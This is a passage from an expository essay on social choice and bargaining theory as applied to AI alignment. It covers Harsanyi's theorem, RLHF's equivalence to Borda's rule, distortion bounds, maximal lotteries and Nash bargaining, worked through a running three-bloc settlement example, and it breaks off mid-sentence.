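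The proof can be sketched with two people, Ann and Ben. Outcome O is worth 0 to both, P is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and Q is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. We can set society's utility for O at 0 and call its utilities for P and Q a and b. A fourth outcome, R, is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben. A gamble with a 50% chance of P, a 30% chance of Q and a 20% chance of O is worth as much as R to each of them. Since both are indifferent between the gamble and R, society must be too. Society also judges gambles by expected utility, so its utility for the gamble, and therefore for R, is 0.5a + 0.3b.

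Society's utility is therefore a times Ann's utility plus b times Ben's. The weight a is positive because P is better than O for Ann and no worse for Ben, and b is positive for the matching reason. Mixing an outcome with O, P or Q extends the argument to larger and negative utilities.

Anyone who rejects the weighted sum must therefore give up a premise. If individuals rank gambles consistently, a society that departs from the sum must either rank gambles inconsistently or sometimes overrule what everybody wants.

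### Who sets the weights

The theorem does not fix the weights. Suppose all of Bloc 1's utilities went up by 30%, to 13 for X, 2.6 for Y and 0 for Z. The bloc would make the same choices as before, between gambles as well as between settlements, but X's total would rise to 570, above Z's 565. If Bloc 3's utilities were cut by 60% instead, Y would win with 430, against 420 for X and 415 for Z. Each settlement wins under some set of weights, so blocs that had agreed only to maximise a weighted sum would still have to agree on the weights before they could choose a settlement.

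Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi saw this in 1955 and accepted that each observer would bring a personal set of weights. Another of his arguments does yield equal weights. An observer judging a society in which he had an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average utility. But an average needs a common unit too. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves the total unchanged, so equal weights have no meaning until everyone's utilities are on a common scale.

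Some proposals set that scale by a formula. The simplest, equal range, scores everyone's best option 10 and their worst 0. Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. It assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, even when one person faces death and another faces a change of flag.

Equal range also lets a threat against a group reduce that group's influence. Suppose someone adds a fourth settlement that would persecute Bloc 1, and the bloc values it at −90, while the other blocs' scales stay the same. Rescaling Bloc 1's utilities to run from 0 to 10 gives 10 for X, 9.2 for Y and 9 for Z. Its preference for X over Z now counts for a tenth as much as before.

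Equal variance gives everyone's utilities the same spread around their average, which favours people with one overriding wish. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an online essay about a hypothetical AI that maximises such a sum, raises the case of people with very "spiky" utility functions. With 100 options, someone who wants only one of them has a standard deviation of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who finds half the options good and half bad has a standard deviation of 0.5. Equalising the variances makes the first person's wish count about five times as much as any preference of the second.

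*Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a forum post, takes as its baseline a random draw that makes one person dictator. It scales each person's utility so that the gap between what they expect from the draw and their best outcome equals one unit. People who would do fairly well from the draw, such as Bloc 2, have a small gap, so their other preferences count for more.

| Scaling | Multipliers for Blocs 1, 2 and 3 | X | Y | Z | Winner |
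|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range (the original figures) | 1, 1, 1 | 450 | 430 | 565 | Z |
| Equal variance | 1, 0.96, 1 | 450 | 416 | 553 | Z |
| Gap from a random dictator | 1, 1.25, 0.79 | 440 | 516 | 591 | Z |
| Bloc 1 raised by 30% | 1.3, 1, 1 | 570 | 454 | 565 | X |
| Bloc 3 cut by 60% | 1, 1, 0.4 | 420 | 430 | 415 | Y |

The three formulas agree here largely because Bloc 2 likes Z almost as much as Y. With other preferences, the formulas could easily disagree, and the parties would again be arguing over which one to use.

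A more ambitious approach is to find out how people's feelings really compare. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this can be done using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. Counting every such increase equally would give a common unit, although people who notice finer differences would then count for more.

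Harsanyi thought that the same psychological laws link everyone's circumstances, upbringing and experience to their utilities. We know these laws poorly, so we often make mistakes when we compare different people's utilities, but he thought the comparisons were still meaningful. He saw perhaps insurmountable difficulties only in comparing the utility people get from cultural activities, such as the pleasure that some claim to get from very esoteric abstract art. Fortunately, he added, few public decisions depend on such cases. But a settlement for all of humanity would depend on many of them, because people fight over religion, nationhood and sacred land.

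### How the gains are spread

Even with agreed weights, the sum doesn't account for who gets the gains. The economist Peter Diamond put this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Under one policy, a fair coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0. Under another, the same person always gets the 1. The total is always 1, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the policies equally. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives both people a fair chance.

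Bloc 1 could make the same complaint about Z. Choosing Z with certainty gives a higher expected total than any lottery that includes X, so maximizing the sum leaves 40% of people with zero utility and no chance of anything better.

Harsanyi replied that society should be as consistent about risk as any rational person. Amartya Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already given the two people equal chances of being in either position. But a lottery over who someone is need not follow the same rules as a lottery over what they get, and Bloc 1 is unlikely to take comfort in an imaginary chance of having been Bloc 3.

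Utilitarians have better replies. One is that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a sum of utilities, unlike a sum of money, already favours fairly equal incomes.

Another argument for a weighted sum is that a rule favouring equal utilities can overrule everybody. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a fair coin decides who gets the larger of two amounts. A very unequal policy pays 81 and 9, and a more equal one pays 64 and 25. Each person expects 45 from the unequal policy and 44.5 from the other, so both prefer the unequal one. A rule that adds up square roots, so that gains count for less the better off someone is, scores the unequal policy at 9 + 3 = 12 and the more equal one at 8 + 5 = 13. It would therefore impose the policy that both people reject. Defenders of the rule can answer that, once the coin has landed, the person with 9 will wish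 the more equal policy had been chosen.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Bloc 2's 9 for Z shows only that it would not accept more than a 10% chance of X in order to get Y instead of Z. Z may be nearly as good for Bloc 2 as Y, or it may be much worse and Bloc 2 may be very cautious. Many other scales put the three settlements in the same order, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't show that the scale that predicts choices between gambles also measures welfare. If Bloc 2's welfare under Z were 3 instead of 9, X would have the highest total welfare.

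Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. Earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the term did not determine how to measure the size of the difference. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities, and the dispute is about language. Greaves accepts, however, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, not one with equal weights.

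Mongin and Pivato are more cautious. They point out that Sen's argument shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and that theorists can add assumptions under which they do.

The dispute over whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure how well people's lives are going matters less for a peaceful order than the choice of weights. A party deciding whether to risk a war acts on its preferences between gambles, and the utilities represent those preferences either way.

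### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, as people do when they bet on a fair die. People who argue about politics usually disagree about both what will happen and what they want. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem fails in such cases. Suppose two people and society each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, society respects unanimity, and the two people rank at least one pair of plans the same way. If the two people's utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical.

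Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem using a plan with two possible results. In one, A gains 20 and B loses 10. In the other, A loses 10 and B gains 20. Each person thinks the result that favours them has a 60% chance, so each expects a gain of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Both prefer the plan to doing nothing, although each thinks the other will probably lose.

In this version the plan adds 10 to the total either way, so a utilitarian could approve of it too. But suppose the loser loses 22 instead of 10. Each person still expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 22 = 3.2, but the total now falls by 2 whoever wins. War can work like this. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident.

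If society gives A and B equal weights and respects their own forecasts, an extra unit of utility for A in the first result is worth 0.6 to society, and a unit for B is worth 0.4. In the second result these values swap. Society would have to count A's utility one and a half times as much as B's in the first result and two-thirds as much in the second. This is impossible for a society that meets the standard conditions for choice under uncertainty, because it has a single utility function for outcomes, whichever result occurs.

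In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) traced the problem to the premise about unanimity. He argued that society need not follow a unanimous preference when people hold it for different reasons, which he called spurious unanimity. A society that accepted this argument could ignore the shared enthusiasm for the war, estimate the probabilities itself and maximise the weighted sum. The parties would then have to accept somebody else's forecast of their own prospects, and whoever made the forecasts would have great power over the result.

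In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in which society respects unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

Averaging people's probabilities can go badly wrong, however, when they have private evidence. Suppose there are three possibilities, and two people, A and B, both start out thinking the second very unlikely. A then learns that the third is false, and B learns that the first is false. Together they could work out that the second must be true. But separately, A gives the first a 96% chance and B gives the third a 96% chance. Each gives the second only 4%, so the average for it is also 4%.

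### Weights that follow successful predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, kept the premise about unanimity and gave up fixed weights. He considered two parties, possibly rival nations, that might build a powerful AI together instead of racing to build one each. They have different utilities and different beliefs, and they want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy could improve on for one party without making the other worse off. Each party judges a policy by its own beliefs. Critch proved that at every step such a policy must choose the action that maximises

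w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability, under the first party's beliefs, of the machine's observations so far, given its actions. E₁ is the utility that party now expects, by its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the other party. The party that predicted the observations better therefore gains influence over what the machine does. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, the relative weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

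In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With fixed equal weights, the robot would split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. But both would rather tell it to give Alice everything if it sees red and Bob everything if it sees green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20. Critch showed that no fixed weights can do as well for both of them.

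His formula produces the bet. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

The bet is also a clear case of what Mongin called spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob agree to it only because they expect opposite outcomes, and the bet reduces their combined utility from 40 to 30 whichever colour appears. Critch counts it as an improvement because both want it beforehand, but Mongin would not accept that as a reason to carry it out.

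Two confident parties might well sign such a contract, because each expects to win the bets and neither has to concede that the other is right about the facts. Critch points out that if they insist on fixed weights, they pass up a deal both would prefer.

The long-run effects are severe, though. If Alice gives ten events in a row a 60% chance, Bob gives each of them 40%, and all ten happen, then her weight becomes about 58 times his. After ten mild disagreements, Bob has less than 2% of the influence over everything the machine does, including matters unrelated to his mistakes. If nations agreed to this rule, the interests of people not yet born would depend on how accurate the signatories' forecasts were.

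Parties who mainly want to have enough would bet less, but their caution delays the transfer without preventing it. If half a cake were worth 29 to both Alice and Bob, the robot would still split the cake after one red reading, since splitting it would score 0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 29 = 29 and giving Alice the whole cake would score 0.9 × 30 = 27. But if the robot took a second, independent reading before dividing the cake and saw red again, giving Alice the whole cake would score 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 and splitting it only 0.82 × 29 = 23.8.

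Critch did not present his theorem as a complete basis for a treaty. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, so the parties must still bargain over the starting weights, and each will compare any offer with what it could get alone. The parties might also lie about their beliefs, utilities or alternatives.

His proof also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change its own mind. But real negotiators have private information. If Bob is unusually eager to bet on green, Alice should wonder what he knows, and she might do better to offer him some control of the machine in exchange for that information.

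## The view that a better voting rule will do

A weighted sum needs everyone's utilities on a common scale, but people who train language models only have records of people choosing between two answers. Many computer scientists accept that, because of Arrow's theorem, every way of combining such records has some fault. They think developers should therefore pick the rule whose faults do the least harm and say which one they picked.

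The best argument for this view is that developers already use a rule, knowingly or not. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues expect an openly chosen rule to make systems fairer, improve answers on matters of fact (a varied group is less likely to miss something important) and win wider acceptance. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) extend the argument about hidden rules to auctions and ranking systems, where machine learning also combines conflicting preferences, often without anyone examining the values that go into it.

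One proposal from Conitzer and colleagues changes a single step of training. Each member of a jury would rank the answers to a prompt, a task now done by one person. A specified voting rule would then merge the rankings, and the model would learn from the result. A more ambitious version trains a second model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate any answer. Developers could then hold a vote among a representative set of simulated raters, even at the moment a user asks a question.

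*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats the training of an AI system as a choice based on a random sample of people and issues, so nobody would have to poll billions of people. On yes-or-no issues, a majority vote in a large enough sample comes close to the policy that matches the most people's wishes. The sample must grow with the variety of possible policies, and it must roughly quadruple each time the permitted error halves. When issues have three or more outcomes, versions of Arrow's theorem apply, so sampling reduces the number of people who must be polled but doesn't remove the voting rule's faults.

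### How RLHF ends up with Borda's rule

The scoring function in RLHF usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for working out rankings from paired contests. It gives every answer a score r, and takes the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B to be

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers adjust the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. Because the formula treats disagreement as noise, blocs that want different things get a single set of scores.

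Halpern and colleagues set out a two-step proof that the scores follow Borda's ranking. First, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its recorded one. If the prediction for A were too low, raising A's score would improve the fit. Second, an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given rival. So the answer with the highest average win rate, the Borda winner, must also have the highest score.

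Suppose raters from the three blocs compared each pair of settlements equally often. The best-fitting scores put Y on top, about 0.07 above X and 0.34 above Z. These scores predict that 52% of people would choose Y over X, but only 35% would. They also predict that 58% would choose Y over Z, but 75% would. Each prediction is 17 points off, but in opposite directions, so the predicted and actual percentages both add up to 110, which is Y's Borda total.

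Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it behaved before. In the ideal case, the new chance of an answer is proportional to its old chance multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If X, Y and Z start out equally likely, a β of 10 gives Y a 65% chance, X 33% and Z 2%, while a β of 50 gives Y 97%. A small lead in score can therefore make the model produce the same answer almost every time.

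Many developers first reduce split judgements to a single label for each pair, recording only which answer the majority preferred. A majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 99%. As Halpern and colleagues explain, fitting scores to those labels gives a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Unlike Borda, Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. But each of the three settlements wins one contest and loses one, so reducing the judgements to majority labels turns a win for Y into a three-way tie.

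Other well-known rules favour X. Ranked-choice voting eliminates Z first, and X then beats Y by 65 to 35 with Bloc 3's votes. A rule called ranked pairs breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, here the 60 to 40 for Z over X, which leaves the order X, Y, Z. If the blocs chose the rule openly, they could at least see what they were arguing about.

### Near-duplicates

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and adding near-copies of an option can change the winner under Borda's rule. Suppose someone adds X2, a settlement almost identical to X that everyone ranks just below it. With four options, a first place earns three points. Per hundred people, X now gets 205 points, Y and Z get 145 each, and X2 gets 105. Y was winning before X2 was added, but now X wins. If people instead split evenly over which version of X is better, both versions get 155 points and still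 finish ahead of Y. Bloc 3 could use the same tactic, since adding two slightly inferior copies of Z would make Z the winner.

Plurality has the opposite problem, because copies of an option split its vote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Each floor gets 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

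Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Answers in a crowded region then count for less, and adding another near-copy hardly changes the scores. Someone still has to define closeness. For chatbot answers, a measure of similarity in meaning may be good enough. But two draft constitutions can differ only in the clause on who commands the army, and the parties would be unlikely to agree to treat them as duplicates.

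### Unanimous preferences that get lost

When each answer can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the Pareto condition, as Borda does. But developers need to score answers that nobody has rated, so they compute the scores from an answer's features. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can violate the Pareto condition by putting B above A even though every rater prefers A.

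In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show the cause with an example that has one rater, three answers, two features and a cap on the overall size of the weights. The rater cares mainly about the second feature. The first answer is far ahead of the others on the first feature, so two of the three comparisons depend mostly on that feature, and the fit puts nearly all its limited weight there. Of the other two answers, one is slightly better on the second feature and slightly worse on the first, so the rater prefers it, but the fitted scores put it last. With several raters, no cap is necessary, because a wide gap between two scores fits badly wherever the raters disagree, and this limits the weights in much the same way.

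A more flexible scoring function does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They recovered it for weighted sums by controlling the data so that the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds unanimity to the fitting problem as a constraint, which works whenever some set of weights can satisfy it.

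These proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in large commercial models. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that when there are many raters, they will rarely all agree on a comparison. They are more concerned about training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A peace settlement resembles that case because it has few parties, and the little they agree on is the most important thing for a rule to preserve.

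### How much welfare a rule can lose

Some rules may come closer than others to choosing the option with the highest total utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by a rule's distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the population where that ratio is largest. Among the three blocs, Borda picks Y, with a total utility of 430, when Z would give 565, so the ratio for this population is 1.31.

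If people always pick the option they prefer, Borda's distortion is infinite, because their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues assume that raters are less consistent. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of picking A over B is given by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to η times the difference in utility. The parameter η, which Gölz and colleagues call β, measures how sharply choices respond to that difference. When η is low, people often pick the worse of two similar answers but seldom the worse of two very different ones, so how often they pick the worse answer shows how strongly they prefer the better one. When η is high, people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, and this information is lost.

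For large η, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about η and at most of the order of η². An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves about η/2. The exact bounds give these figures:

| η | Chance of picking an answer better by 0.1 | Chance of picking an answer better by 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
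| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

No rule can beat Nash learning's guarantee if each rater judges only one pair and there are many possible answers. To see why, let η be 10. Suppose 32% of raters value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 68% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group almost always picks A. The second group picks it 27% of the time, because it has little at stake. Together they choose A in about half of its comparisons, and comparisons between the other answers are also even. No rule can therefore single out A from the results, although its average utility is more than four times that of any other answer.

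These bounds for RLHF assume that training can move the model any distance from where it started. If that distance is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, or without any bound, depending on which pairs the raters see. Suppose the original model almost never gives the best answer. Under the limit, training must then favor one of two others, whose scores came mainly from comparisons with the best answer and hardly at all from comparisons with each other, so it can easily favor the wrong one. Nash learning keeps its η/2 guarantee under the limit. The exponential result relies on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the model tends to give, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do without one.

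These results are for worst cases, and typical populations may lose far less. Using the measure also requires putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, as the weighted sum does.

### What a second question reveals

Suppose half a population picks A over B. Everyone might be indifferent and choosing at random, or half might desperately want A and the other half B. One answer per person cannot distinguish these populations, but a second question that depends on the same difference between A and B can. If the randomness in each person's answers is independent from one question to the next, about a quarter of the indifferent population will side with A both times, compared with half of the divided population.

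According to Halpern and colleagues, two research teams have turned this kind of reasoning into proofs. Two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people exist and in what proportions, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and some further structural conditions hold. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also reveal this, and how long someone takes to reply gives some information about how much they care.

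Knowing the types lets a designer optimize for something other than total utility. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the even answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer with only one comparison per person could not tell which answer was the even one.

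The method still has to assume that everyone is equally prone to mistakes. A careful rater with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference can give the same replies, because the formula depends only on η multiplied by the difference in utility. A second question recovers information about intensity, but comparing intensity between people depends on this assumption, which can't be tested from their choices.

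### A lottery that no majority wants to replace

The maximal lottery avoids breaking a Condorcet cycle at an arbitrary point by giving each option in it a chance. To find it for the three blocs, start with the margins. X beats Y by 30 points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 20. Let x, y and z be the chances of the three settlements. The lottery must do at least as well, on average, against any single settlement as that settlement does against it. Here the balance is exact:

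- Against X: 20z − 30y = 0
- Against Y: 30x − 50z = 0
- Against Z: 50y − 20x = 0

Since the chances add up to 100%, X gets 50%, Y gets 20% and Z gets 30%. Each settlement's chance matches the margin between the other two. Y, which won the Borda count, has the smallest chance.

The lottery gives Bloc 1 an expected utility of 5.4, Bloc 2 4.7 and Bloc 3 4.0, so no bloc faces certain defeat. Weighted by bloc size, these add up to 480.5, well below the 565 that Z would guarantee, because the lottery does not take utilities into account.

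Nash learning applies the same idea to a language model. Developers train the model against rival versions of itself, using a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer rather than to score each answer. They aim for a version that no rival beats more than half the time. Nash learning has low distortion because the possible rivals include the version with the highest average utility, and the trained model must at least tie with it. Gölz and colleagues show that a model whose average utility was too far below that rival's would lose to it more than half the time.

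Under the lottery, a bloc can still gain by lying about its preferences. If Bloc 2 claims to rank the settlements Z, Y, X, then Z appears to beat both of the others by 60 to 40, and the lottery chooses Z with certainty. Bloc 2 gets 9 instead of 4.7. The lottery also does not always share out influence. When one option beats all the others, even by 51 to 49, the lottery always chooses it, and the 49% have no chance of a different result.

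### Keeping several scores

A developer who wants the model to reflect a 51–49 split can fit several weighted scoring functions instead of one. For the three blocs, three functions weighted 40%, 35% and 25% reproduce all the pairwise results exactly, which no single score can do. Some developers sort raters into groups by demographic traits or by how they vote, and fit a function to each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that skips the sorting and searches for a small set of functions, each consistent on its own, whose combined choices match the recorded percentages on each pair.

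A chatbot can use such a set to show the user a few different answers, draft a statement that all the groups might accept, follow the function closest to the user's own views, or pick a function at random each time. Following the user avoids the conflict when the answer affects nobody else, although it may also tell people only what they already believe. When the answer does affect others, the set describes the disagreement accurately but does not settle what to do. Picking a function at random works like a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's ranking decides the outcome, except that the choice is among blocs rather than people.

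### Rules that give no reason to lie

Ratings are easy to manipulate when a developer averages them. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the rater is honest, the average is 5. A rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 the rater wants. If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying.

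The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may hold any preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a narrower case that leaves more room for a good voting rule. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. A model's effect on everyone then depends only on the average amount of each feature it delivers, which they call its impact. Choosing a model means choosing a point in the set of possible impacts, and each person's welfare rises steadily across that set in the direction given by their weights.

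In this setting, they proved that people have no reason to lie under any rule that treats each question the model will face as a separate vote, counts only which side each person takes, and never makes an answer less likely because more people support it. Exaggerating doesn't help because the rule ignores how strongly people favor a side. Random dictatorship is one such rule. Developers would not need a separate model for each person, because a single model that mixes its answers in the right proportions gives each person the same expected utility as separate models would, either exactly or as closely as developers like.

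If RLHF training covers the same questions as later use, a model that picks answers with the probabilities its scores predict has the same average effect on everyone as asking a randomly chosen rater each time. In the example of the three blocs, the scores give the wrong probabilities for each pair of settlements, but a model that follows them still chooses each settlement as often overall as random raters would. If developers instead push the model towards the highest score, the same scores amount to Borda.

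Random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but in the worst case it achieves only a negligible fraction of the best possible total welfare. This happens when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly wants the opposite, because almost every draw then goes against the small group. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and whom a self-driving car should spare, and the loss in those cases was limited.

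They also consider maximising the sum while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Among 2,387 people who rated chatbot answers, the plain sum, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented this but lowered the average, and higher minimums lowered it more. For the three blocs, the best lottery that gives each an expected utility of at least 4 selects X with a 40% chance and Z with 60%. Its total is 519, compared with 480.5 for the maximal lottery.

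But a floor rewards people for understating how much an outcome is worth to them. If Bloc 1 claims that X is worth only 8 to it, the rule must raise X's chance to 50% to bring the bloc up to 4, and the bloc's true expected utility becomes 5. The floors and weights also give power to whoever sets them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to decide who should set them.

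### From a chatbot's answers to a political order

These tools suit the chatbots they were designed for, which answer the same kind of question again and again. Over many conversations, a mixture of 50% X, 20% Y and 30% Z gives each bloc something close to its expected share, and a user who dislikes one reply can ask again or go elsewhere. Errors do little harm, and developers can correct the rule in the next version. An advanced AI system that ran public services would face many similar decisions, and a well-chosen voting rule could settle them once people had agreed on the larger order.

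That larger order is chosen only once. The lottery's expected utilities of 5.4, 4.7 and 4.0 apply only before the draw. Afterwards one bloc has nothing, and whether it would comply is a separate question. The temptation to misreport preferences also grows. In the August version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is not a major problem for present chatbots but will probably matter more as algorithms enter more consequential parts of social life.

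People who disagree about chatbots can also use different ones. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and go to two different ones. They add that a government that adopted two AI systems for its citizens would in effect split the country, and that separate systems with different goals might come into conflict. The settlement is meant to prevent such a conflict between blocs that share a planet.

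Voting on one question at a time fails for another reason, even if everyone votes honestly and utilities are simple sums. Suppose each of the three blocs has a veto over later decisions. Keeping its own veto raises a bloc's utility by 3, and each veto that another bloc keeps lowers it by 1. If they vote on each veto separately, every bloc votes to keep its own and abolish the other two, so majorities of 60%, 65% and 75% abolish all three. Every bloc ends up with a utility of 0, but each would have had 1 if they had kept all three vetoes.

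Random dictatorship does no better here. The winning bloc would keep its own veto and abolish the others, so the draw is worth 0.6 to Bloc 1, 0.4 to Bloc 2 and nothing to Bloc 3. All three blocs would prefer to keep every veto, but each would have to give up abolishing the others' vetoes to keep its own, and neither rule allows that trade.

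## The view that parties should bargain

A bargain would let the blocs trade vetoes in this way, and bargaining theorists think peace comes from such deals. They start with the disagreement point, which in a conflict is the expected result of fighting, and look for an agreement that every party prefers to it.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first AI powerful enough to take over the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the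 suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If each side values that outcome at 60, both should take the deal, even if each thinks the other's values are worthless.

Voting or adding up preferences doesn't determine whether the losers will comply. A deal that every party prefers to fighting is by definition a peaceful order, although parties may still fight if they misjudge their chances of winning or distrust each other's promises.

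### What the three blocs could get by fighting

Suppose each bloc's chance of winning a war equals its share of the population, the winner imposes its favourite settlement, and the war costs every bloc 2 units of utility. Fighting is then worth:

- Bloc 1: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 − 2 = 2.7
- Bloc 2: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 − 2 = 3.75
- Bloc 3: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 − 2 = 1.3

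Each of the three settlements gives some bloc a utility of 0, which is less than that bloc expects from a war. Any rule that picks one of them therefore leaves at least one bloc preferring to fight. Y, the Borda winner, leaves two blocs preferring to fight, because it also gives Bloc 1 a utility of only 2, which is less than Bloc 1 expects from a war.

The blocs can do better if they can divide the world's territory and resources among settlements X, Y and Z. Assume that a bloc's utility is then the average of its utilities for the three settlements, weighted by each settlement's share. If the blocs held a lottery instead, the bloc that lost the draw would again prefer to fight.

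The simplest division is by strength, with 40% for X, 35% for Y and 25% for Z. It gives the blocs 4.7, 5.75 and 3.3, each exactly 2 more than fighting would, because they get the average result of the war without the losses from fighting. Many other divisions would also keep the peace, including one that used the maximal lottery's percentages as shares, so the blocs still need a way to choose among them.

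### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what a reasonable agreement between two parties would look like. His conditions are usually stated as four:

- Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Independence of scale: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utilities does not change the agreement.
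- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options other than the agreed one does not change the agreement, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that give both parties at least what they would get without one, it picks the agreement that maximises

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

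To see why, take the agreement with the highest product and rescale the utilities so that each party gets 0 from disagreement and 1 from this agreement. The two utilities then add up to at most 2 in every possible agreement. If they added up to more than 2 in some agreement, mixing a little of it into the first one would raise the product above 1. Suppose the parties could have any pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less. Their positions would be identical, so efficiency and symmetry would give each of them 1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then implies that removing the imaginary options leaves that agreement in place.

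The condition on scale removes a problem with the weighted sum, under which raising all of Bloc 1's utilities by 30% made X win. Under Nash's rule, the same change also raises Bloc 1's utility from fighting by 30%, so every product grows by the same factor and the same agreement wins. The rule does not require anyone to compare one bloc's gain with another's.

With three parties, the rule multiplies three gains. For the three blocs, the product is highest at about 40% X, 5% Y and 55% Z, which is worth 4.1, 5.4 and 6.3. Every possible division satisfies

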